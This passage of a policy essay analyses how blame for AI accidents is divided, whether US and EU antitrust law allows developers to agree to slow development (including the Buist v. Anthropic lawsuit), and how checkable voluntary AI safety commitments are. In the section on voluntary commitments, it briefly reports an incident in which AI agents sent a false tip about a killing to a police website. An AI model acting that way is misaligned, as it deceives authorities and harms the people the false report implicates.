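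They give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if judged by what the doctor knew, but high if judged by what a doctor ought to have known after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. The second standard is much better for judging developers, because under the first, A could reduce its blame by not testing its model.

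### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

Sometimes nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Braham and van Hees call this a *responsibility void* in *Voids or Fragmentation*. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether they mean Grand Central Station or Café Central, and they go to different places. Each is responsible for where they went but not for the failure to meet, because neither could have chosen a place that made a meeting more likely.

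This is a coordination failure for which no one is to blame, and something similar could happen in AI. Two developers might want to warn each other about a dangerous flaw but watch different reporting channels. However, both the friends and the developers could have telephoned each other beforehand. If we include that earlier omission, someone is responsible again. Braham and van Hees make a similar point about a committee member who voted against a bad decision. She seems innocent if we look only at the vote, but perhaps not if the committee could never have met without her.

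A voting rule can also make it seem that no one is responsible for an outcome. The philosopher Philip Pettit described three workers who vote on whether to give up some pay for a safety device. All three oppose the sacrifice, each for a different reason, but it goes through because they vote on each reason separately. The reverse could happen in a safety body run by three developers that orders a pause if a majority agrees that any one of three dangers is present. If each developer saw a different danger, all three would favor a pause, but no danger would get a majority and the body would not order one.

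| | Cyberattack danger? | Biological danger? | Loss of control? | Wants a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

Every member wants a pause, but no single danger gets a majority, so the body doesn't order a pause. If an accident follows, each member can say it voted honestly and wanted the pause. Pettit would hold only the group responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that a member's responsibility depends on whether it could reasonably have voted against its own beliefs. In this version, a member who voted yes on all three dangers would have avoided being a cause. We may not want to demand that of experts voting on facts. But the members could at least have proposed a direct vote on the pause, and whoever wrote the voting rule should have noticed that it could block something every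 member wanted.

Braham and van Hees also consider decision procedures in which no single person can force whichever outcome they choose. They prove that for a large class of these procedures, voids can be ruled out only if responsibility may be *fragmented*, meaning that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. In their example, a hiring committee is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie by voting for Ben. Ben and Alice are both social choice theorists, so the member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a theorist, but not for the hiring of a man.

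No single party in the examples above fully controls the outcome. Even with one government, G can guarantee safety but can't cause an accident if all the developers hold back. So we should expect an honest account of an AI accident to divide responsibility among several parties. It might hold A responsible for a skipped test and G for the lack of a rule, without holding anyone responsible for every feature of what happened.

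Even when several people are responsible, their combined responsibility may seem too small for the harm. Da Silva discusses disasters such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which other writers have used as possible examples, in *Responsibility Gaps* (2024). Individuals were responsible for the crash, but on leading theories their responsibility does not cover all the harm. Shapley values can't fall short in this way because they are defined to add up to 1. That makes them convenient for dividing compensation, but it doesn't show that the parties deserve blame equal to the harm.

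### If an agreement might not have worked

Everything so far assumes that restraint would have prevented the accident. But an agreement might limit the wrong thing, or a signatory might cheat. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame can account for this doubt. Suppose that in the one-government case there was a 60% chance that restraint would have worked, and a 40% chance that the accident would have happened anyway because of a flaw nobody could have found. G's degree of blame is then 0.6 × 1, or 0.6, and each developer's is 0.6 × 1/3, or 0.2.

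The reason for the doubt matters, however. Suppose the 40% is instead the chance that a foreign developer, D, was also far enough ahead to cause the accident by itself. D's choice to race would then also have had to change to prevent the accident, so G has a degree of 1/2 and A, B and C have 1/4 each. G's blame is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2, or 0.8, and each of the three developers' is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/4, or 0.3. Another wrongdoer reduces their blame less than bad luck does, which seems right, since a government that points to a reckless foreign company has a weaker excuse than one that points to an undetectable flaw.

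The damage attributed to a party also depends on whether we calculate it before or after the harm. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a farmer sprays insecticide that raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so before anyone is ill, the spraying adds $30 to the neighbour's expected cost. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that he would not have caught it without the spraying is 10/30, or one third, so the farmer's share of the damage is $100. This assumes that the spray never prevents a cold.

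We can do the same calculation for AI with the estimates of catastrophic risk from competition that Saeri and colleagues collected, which were 16.6% under business as usual and about 7% with reasonable precautions. If a catastrophe followed business as usual, the chance that those precautions would have prevented it is (16.6 − 7)/16.6, or about 58%. If the second estimate were 9%, the chance would be about 46%. Many civil courts require a victim to prove, roughly, that precautions would probably have prevented the harm, so an error of two percentage points in a forecast could change whether that standard is met.

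A party that blocked the negotiations should not get the full benefit of this uncertainty. If A refused even to discuss a limit, its refusal is the reason nobody can know what terms the others would have accepted or how well the limit would have worked. It would be fair to assume that the limit would have worked about as well as comparable limits have elsewhere, unless A produces evidence that it would not. The same applies to a government that refused to convene talks.

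### How people divide blame in groups

Psychologists have tested whether people's judgments follow any of these measures. In *Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010), 69 participants each played a game with three computer players. In each of ten rounds, participants had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. They then saw everyone's answers and whether the team had won, and rated each player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10.

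The participants played under one of three rules. Under the first, the team lost if the players' errors added up to more than 6. Under the second, it lost if any player was off by more than 2. Under the third, it won only if at least one player was exactly right. The second rule resembles the position of developers without a government, since one careless member is enough for failure.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared the ratings with three models. One based responsibility on the size of a player's error. Another, the but-for test, gave full responsibility to any player whose answer was decisive and none to the others. The last used Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, multiplied by 10. In one possible round under the game's second rule, the players are off by 4, 1, 2 and 3, and the team loses because two of them exceed the limit.

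| Player's error | Matching model | But-for model | Chockler and Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Chockler and Halpern's measure fitted participants' ratings best, with a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for matching. It was the best fit for 52 of the 69 participants, and matching was the best fit for the other 17, leaving none for the but-for test. So people don't seem to accept that no one is to blame for a shared failure just because no single person could have prevented it.

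The fit was far from perfect. Participants also gave more responsibility to players who made larger errors. The measure ignores error size, and Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that a weighted version might do better. The stakes were low (a chance to win part of a £150 prize draw), and participants had no information about whether anyone had been careless on purpose. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) later extended the same kind of model into a more general framework for outcomes with more causes than were needed.

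Whom a person works with also affects how much blame they get. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reports three experiments in which people put more blame on someone who failed if that person's complement had succeeded than if their substitute had. Two developers who must both hold back are complements, while a government that could order restraint is a substitute for them. If B and C hold back in the one-government case and A races, A's degree of responsibility rises from 1/3 to 1, because its choice is now decisive. If people judge developers as they judged the players in these experiments, the public will blame developers that keep racing more when others hold back.

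Intentions matter as well. In *The dice are cast*, Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Kareev (2010) had participants judge teams of three computer players. Each player chose one of three dice, which differed in price and in their chances of a high roll, and the team won if its total passed a threshold. Participants considered both the die a player chose and the number it rolled, but more of them relied on the choice than on the roll. A developer that paid for thorough testing but was unlucky might therefore expect more sympathy than one that tested little, provided the public can find out what each spent.

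People may judge those who make a company's decisions differently from those who carry them out. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) tested a familiar pattern in which people blame someone for a bad side effect but don't praise them for a good one. The pattern appeared for those who made the decision but not for those who implemented it, which suggests that participants judged implementers less in moral terms. If the same is true of AI companies, the public will blame executives, and engineers who knew a test had been skipped may escape blame even when they could have refused to release the model.

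## Whether competing developers may lawfully agree to slow down

A developer that never agreed to slow down may say that an agreement would have been illegal. This claim reduces the developer's responsibility only if it is true, in which case the state shares the responsibility because it made the law and can change it.

Doubt about the law can be enough to prevent an agreement. In the second table above, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each developer and racing alone is worth 9. Suppose each developer expects lawsuits to cost it 2 if both keep to an agreement. Mutual restraint is then worth only 8, so A does better by racing even if it is sure that B will hold back. Trust could have solved the original game, but the expected lawsuits turn it into a prisoner's dilemma, as would any expected cost above 1. A government that could easily remove the doubt but doesn't is partly responsible for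 the race that follows, and so is a developer that never asks what the law allows.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main US law against cartels, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would ban many ordinary business contracts, so the Supreme Court has limited it to unreasonable restraints. Courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

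Some agreements between competitors are illegal *per se*, including agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or restrict output. A plaintiff doesn't have to show that such an agreement harmed the market, and the defendants can't justify it by its good effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing their harms to competition against their benefits to it.

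A court could see a pact to slow AI development as a restriction on output. Holland & Knight thinks that if the court decided the pact had no other purpose, no safety justification would be likely to make it lawful. The Supreme Court was similarly strict in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), where lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. had refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though better pay might well have improved their clients' defence.

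Developers could argue against the per se label. "Output" usually means how much companies sell, and a developer can train its next model more slowly while selling as much of its current one as customers want. Judges also tend to reserve the per se rule for kinds of agreements they know well, and they have little experience with agreements to slow research for safety.

But even if developers won that argument, a court would still judge their agreement under the rule of reason, and *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) would be an obstacle. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would produce cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that the rule of reason "does not support a defense based on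 the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". An industry that believes competition is too dangerous has to ask Congress for an exemption.

The usual case for pacing is that competition makes AI dangerous, which is very close to the argument the engineers lost. Developers could try arguing instead that their agreement helps competition. Most customers can't judge how safe a model is, so a shared test might help them compare products and reward the safer ones. This is a fair defence of a shared test but a weak defence of a limit on training speed, because customers learn nothing from the limit.

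### Agreements on pace and other safety work

Developers can cooperate in many useful ways without discussing pace. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said in a statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal briefing published by Mondaq, the statement covered technical matters such as threat signatures and defensive measures, and not prices, output, costs or strategic plans. Warnings about a flaw in a model or a new kind of misuse are similar to those technical matters, while talks about release dates, investment in training or the speed of research are much closer to what the statement left out.

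| What developers do | Likely position under section 1 |
|---|---|
| Each slows down on its own | No agreement, so section 1 doesn't apply |
| Warn one another about attacks and flaws | Low risk if they share only technical information |
| Fund or run safety tests together | Rule of reason, and usually defensible |
| Adopt a common test before release | Rule of reason, if the process is open and the test measures safety |
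| Agree on a maximum amount of computing power or a release date | High risk, and possibly illegal per se |
| Jointly ask Congress for a limit | Protected as petitioning the government |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust liability. Courts judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government risks only actual damages instead of triple damages. But the Act excludes most terms that restrict a member's own research outside the venture. Developers could probably use it to build a joint testing laboratory, but not to agree to train more slowly.

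The hardest cases are in the middle of the table. Suppose developers agree that any model that can break into software at a certain rate must pass a set of safety tests before they develop it further. Holland & Knight calls this a capability checkpoint. If a competent developer can get a model through the tests in two weeks, the agreement is mainly about quality, but if nobody knows how to pass them, the agreement stops development as a cap would.

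A standards body could write such tests, but competitors have abused standards bodies too. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit (piping for electrical wires) wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, and the proposal to approve plastic lost by four votes. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying. It accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition if their procedures stop people with an economic interest from biasing the result. An AI standards body would be safer, legally and otherwise, if the leading developers didn't control the votes.

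### From Amodei's essay to a lawsuit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps. The first was to place independent evaluators inside each company, and Anthropic promised to admit them whatever its rivals did. The second was for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

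Holland & Knight quotes a footnote in Amodei's essay that mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Amodei also wrote in the essay that the government need not take part in the talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The word "conversations" makes the request sound smaller than it was. Developers can already discuss most technical dangers, so they mainly need a waiver for talks that might end in a limit on the pace of development, which is how Miller (2026) describes the request in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

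Mediation without a waiver might not have protected anyone. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known about their scheme to keep prices up. The Supreme Court answered that officials who "winked at" a scheme could not make it legal, because Congress had not given them that power.

Elon Musk, who heads the developer SpaceXAI, posted that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, Altman wrote that OpenAI did "not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before beginning work to give the public confidence in AI safety. OpenAI's Chris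 Lehane then said the company needed no waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google.

Altman and Amodei may not have disagreed about the law. Altman was describing work that probably needs no antitrust exemption, while Amodei's second step included limits that probably need one. OpenAI can't cite antitrust law to explain any failure to share warnings or tests, since its own executives have said that the law allows such work.

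On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies broke section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and they want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

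### How strong the *Buist* case is

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press coverage, and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, his rivals' replies were the acceptance, and Lehane's remark that three of the companies had already worked together for several weeks was the confirmation. They trace the coordination to July and the statement *Pacing the Frontier*.

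Before the plaintiffs can collect evidence from the companies, they must allege facts that make an agreement plausible. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, because each may have reached the same decision alone. Musk did not commit to anything specific by saying "Dario is right". Nobody named a limit, a starting date or a penalty, and Anthropic then released new models in September and November. Individual employees signed the July statement to ask the US government for help, and the law protects such requests. Lehane's remark is better evidence because it describes dealings between competitors, but he said the dealings were about safety, and the plaintiffs would have to show that they were also about speed.

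The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The inference is weak because a careful company asks about the law before it acts. A rule under which an offer and a polite reply could amount to a conspiracy would also be a bad one. A developer that will hold back only if its rivals do ought to offer them terms, but under that rule its safest course would be to say nothing. Developers can reduce the legal risk by making their offers to the government and asking it to bind everyone.

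The plaintiffs claim that a slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable. If it costs 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the damages would be $120 million, or $360 million when tripled, and the plaintiffs could collect the full amount from any one of the companies. The loss is hard to prove, because nobody knows what the models would have been like without the alleged agreement, or how many subscribers a worse accident would have hurt.

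The plaintiffs don't deny that AI development needs to slow down, but they think competitors have no right to decide this among themselves. They call the alleged agreement a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", and their lead lawyer warned that private deals between profit-seeking companies could let AI "spin out of human control". Their view of who should decide is reasonable, but Congress might not pass a law even if the private agreement is stopped.

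SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On November 16, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to sever the claims against it. That ruling was procedural, and as of early December the court does not appear to have decided whether the companies made an agreement or whether it would be illegal.

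Meanwhile, a group of nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta in a California state court on November 12. Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*, reports that the nonprofits want to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control. The four companies now face one lawsuit for slowing down together and another for not stopping. A company could avoid this conflict by deciding on its own to stop, which would give the nonprofits what they want without an agreement with anyone.

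### Whether developers should have an exemption

By early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This request is broader than Amodei's "narrow waiver".

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called combining regulation with an antitrust exemption "moat-digging". He meant that the leading companies would use rules to keep new competitors out and an exemption to stop competing with one another. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, though he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

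Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) compares Anthropic to the "Bootleggers and Baptists" of the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that preachers and illegal sellers of alcohol both supported bans on legal sales. The article argues that Anthropic plays both roles, and objects that the company accepts a burden voluntarily and then asks the state to put the same burden on its rivals.

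Whether an agreement protects leading developers from newcomers depends on what it limits. Suppose the leaders are at level 10 on a capability scale and a newcomer is at 7. If the leaders agree not to pass 11 for a year and the newcomer remains free to improve, it can catch up. But if every developer must pay $50 million for audits, or the leaders agree that nobody may improve by more than one level a year, the newcomer stays behind. Ferguson's suspicion therefore applies more to expensive entry requirements and equal speed limits than to a ceiling on the most advanced models. Amodei gave his critics some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", since a plan that preserves everyone's advantage also preserves the leaders' advantage over newcomers.

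Other officials were more open to cooperation but didn't think it needed an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said anyone at a leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said antitrust law doesn't prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, thought existing law was enough to deal with dangerous products. A waiver also met resistance in Congress, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

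These answers mostly concern the legally safe forms of cooperation in the table. Officials who say that safety work needs no antitrust exemption are probably right about warnings and joint tests, but none of them has said that competitors may jointly limit the pace of development. Antitrust law therefore doesn't excuse a developer's failure to share warnings or take part in joint tests, but officials can't cite their reassurances about that work as evidence that developers were free to agree on pace.

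In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most rejected an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan, or advisory opinions from the FTC. One warned of the "long history" of industries using safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Another thought *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents the agencies from accepting less competition in exchange for safety, but still preferred guidance to legislation because it is easier to change.

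Agency guidance seems to be the right remedy for legal doubts about testing and threat information, but a much poorer one for doubts about a limit on the pace of development. If *Professional Engineers* means that a safety benefit can't count in an agreement's favor, the agencies can promise not to sue, but they can't make the limit legal. In that case, the developers who asked Congress for an exemption asked the right body, even if they asked for too much. A better exemption would open the agreement to every developer, put public officials in charge of it, and expire after a fixed time.

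### Two disputes about carmakers and pollution

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution-control equipment. The companies had told California that they could not install exhaust controls before their 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent manufacturers in 1964, the carmakers installed controls on their 1966 models. The case ended that autumn in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The carmakers admitted no wrongdoing but promised not to agree to delay such equipment again.

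Much of the suspicion of AI pacing comes from this history. The carmakers also said that the technology wasn't ready, and their alleged agreement also set a common speed for research. But they were accused of delaying technology that protected the public, while an AI pact is supposed to delay the dangerous technology and leave more time for protection. An investigator could check this by asking whether spending on safety research rose during the slowdown. If it fell along with other spending, the AI agreement would look much more like the carmakers'.

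The second dispute began in July 2019, when Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California's air regulator to meet emission standards stricter than those the Trump administration was planning. The Justice Department opened an inquiry in August into whether the four had illegally agreed with one another, and closed it in February 2020 without taking action. John Elias, a lawyer in the department, later told Congress that the antitrust division's leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after the president attacked the deal on Twitter.

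California's part in the deal probably helped the carmakers, because companies that each make their own promise to a regulator don't need an agreement with one another. AI developers could copy this by each promising the same limit to a state or federal agency, with the promise taking effect only when the others have signed. The agency would have to do the negotiating, because a plan that the companies first settled among themselves could still be a conspiracy. However, the closed inquiry isn't a legal precedent, and it shows that an administration hostile to a safety deal can burden the companies involved without going to court.

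### European law

The European Union's main rule against cartels, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, also covers agreements made elsewhere if they restrict competition in the EU. It leaves somewhat more room for a safety argument than American law does. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In 1999, the European Commission used this exception to approve an agreement by washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits.

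The Commission has also punished an agreement that held technology back. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. A joint limit on AI training would have to look more like the washing-machine agreement. The developers would need evidence that the limit made AI safer for European users, and that a milder measure, such as a shared test, would not have achieved the same result. Approval in Europe would not protect them in an American court.

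### What a ruling or a letter would settle

If the judge dismisses *Buist* because the public statements don't amount to an agreement, developers will be able to discuss pacing in public with less fear, but they still won't know whether an actual agreement would be legal. They would learn much more from a ruling that a pact to slow down is illegal per se, which would also shift a good part of the responsibility for the lack of a pact to Congress. That ruling would not bind other judges unless an appeals court upheld it.

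A business review letter could come sooner. The developers would describe their exact plan, and the Justice Department would say whether it intended to sue. A favourable letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, though Mondaq notes that courts may find agency guidance persuasive. The department can also change its position, which matters when the president has called the danger from AI a hoax. A refusal would also be useful, because it would show that the developers had asked and the federal government had obstructed them. Developers who say the law prevents an agreement should be able to show that they requested a letter.

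The president may be able to offer stronger protection without a new law. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, he can approve voluntary agreements that help the national defence, and companies that keep to the terms gain a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies. It is uncertain whether a slowdown would qualify, and the attorney general would have to find that no less restrictive agreement could achieve the same purpose. But an administration that never examined this option could not easily claim that it had no way to act.

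A law that limits every developer directly would avoid most of these problems, because companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with one another. Amodei proposed federal legislation of this kind on November 30, with speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Competitors may lobby for such a law together, even if it would reduce competition, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961) that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid joint campaigns for legislation. So antitrust law might excuse a developer for not signing a private pact on pace, but it can't excuse one for failing to slow down by itself or to support a law that would slow everyone.

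## Whether voluntary commitments make anyone answerable

A developer can make a promise on its own without an antitrust exemption. Since 2023, developers have made many voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law required. Governments have often accepted these in place of rules, so it matters whether anyone has to answer for it when a developer breaks one.

Suppose developers A and B both release models without testing whether criminals could use them to attack hospitals. A never mentioned such a test, so its critics must first show that a careful developer would have run one. B had promised to run the test and publish the result before each release. If B has published nothing by release day, it has broken that promise. It can hardly call the standard unreasonable, since it chose the standard itself, and it can't say that the job belonged to someone else.

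That makes B easier to criticise than A. But B isn't answerable unless someone can demand an explanation and impose a consequence.

### What makes a promise checkable

A checkable promise specifies an act, a date, someone who will verify it, and a consequence for failure. "We will keep our models secure" includes none of these, whereas a developer would include all four by promising that "By March 1, this auditor will publish whether we passed this test, and we will not release the model until we pass."

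The better a verifier is at catching breaches, the smaller the penalty needed to deter them. In the first table above, a developer gains at most 3 by racing. If its chance of being caught is *d* and the penalty is *F*, it does better by holding back whenever *d* × *F* is more than 3. A penalty of 3.4 is enough if an inspector catches nine breaches in ten, but it has to exceed 30 if outsiders would notice only one in ten.

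In the second table, a promise might work without any penalty, because A will hold back once it is more than 75% sure that B will too. Suppose A starts out 60% sure that B will hold back, and every developer that intends to hold back would promise to do so. If a developer that intends to race would make the same promise a quarter of the time, hearing it from B raises A's confidence to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25), or about 86%, and A holds back. If a developer that intends to race would always make the promise, A's confidence stays at 60% and A races. So a rival learns very little from a promise that requires no sacrifice to make and that nobody can check.

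### Three sets of promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration, which published them in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to a second set of promises, which the policy archive AGORA lists as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments (2024).

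On September 29, 2026, Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All the companies except SpaceXAI had already made the 2023 commitments.

The table gives one point for meeting a test and half a point for partly meeting it.

| Test | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
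| Specific act | Partly: publish safety reports, but also "empower" safety teams | Partly: publish a safety framework, but each company sets its own danger thresholds | Partly: four layers of control, with no minimum content |
| Date | Partly: starts at once, with no deadlines | Yes: frameworks due by the next summit, in France | No |
| Named verifier | No | No | Partly: an external auditor, but no name |
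| Consequence | No | No | No |
| Total out of 4 | 1 | 1½ | 1 |

In the July 2023 version of the voluntary commitments, promises about particular models, such as testing them before release, applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means the day of release, a second-place developer could release its best model ever without these promises applying, because the leader's model was stronger. If it means July 2023, the promises cover almost every leading model since then. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares each model with the same company's previous best, so the second-place developer's new model would be covered. But it also adds that companies need to test for dangers such as biological weapons only "where relevant", and it lets the companies decide what is relevant.

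The Seoul signatories made the strictest promise in the three sets of commitments. They committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, and they made no exception for cases where rivals were careless. Anthropic signed, and its later decision to drop its pledge to pause is hard to reconcile with that promise. Signatories could change their approach if they publicly explained why, and Anthropic gave its reasons. However, that allowance covers how a company meets the commitments, and it is doubtful that it also covers whether the company must stop.

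The Seoul signatories promised only to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess whether the companies follow their own frameworks, so a company could keep this promise by saying that no outsiders are involved.

In the 2026 accord, the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee it all. The newsletter AI Central complains that the accord uses "should" throughout and that the companies already did these things. But the companies still made a promise, because they also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

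The external auditor is an improvement on 2023. The journalist David Sanger (2026) also credits the companies with agreeing to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. Under the published terms, though, the auditors report to the board committee. This makes a company's engineers answerable to its directors, but it doesn't make the company answerable to anyone outside. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the signatories also didn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company could therefore keep its commitment while choosing a lenient auditor and giving it an easy task.

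Companies that did not sign the accord have promised even less. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's 2023 commitments still stand, though, because the companies that made them intended them to last until regulations covered the same issues.

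Governments were parties to these arrangements too. The Biden administration called its commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. In the 2026 accord, the signatories said only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law. The Los Angeles Times reported that the White House did not answer directly when AP asked how the administration would monitor the companies. A government shares the blame for a company's broken promise if it accepted the promise and then didn't check whether the company was keeping it.

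When Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website, the White House said that notifying the government and fixing such problems were "not optional". But the administration had just signed an accord whose commitments were all voluntary, so it is unclear what it would have done if Anthropic had not disclosed the incident.

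### Whether companies kept their word

The fullest study of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company restricts access to model weights to the staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

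The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The 16 companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. They averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, which they did by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

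A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. These reasons only partly excuse a zero on weight security, because for each weight-security indicator at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

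Some of the high scores are also too generous. The companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because half of them make no models that generate either and got the points automatically. Without that commitment, the overall average falls from 53% to about 47%. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection.

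The two researchers at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or about a quarter. If careful readers with no stake in the result can disagree this often about whether a company kept its commitments, a company accused of breaking one will usually have a plausible reply. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as keeping them.

The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments mostly described what those companies were already doing rather than improving it.

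The Seoul commitments had a clearer test, since each signatory had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. By GovAI's count, only 12 companies had adopted such frameworks by early 2026, so at least four of the original 16 signatories had not.

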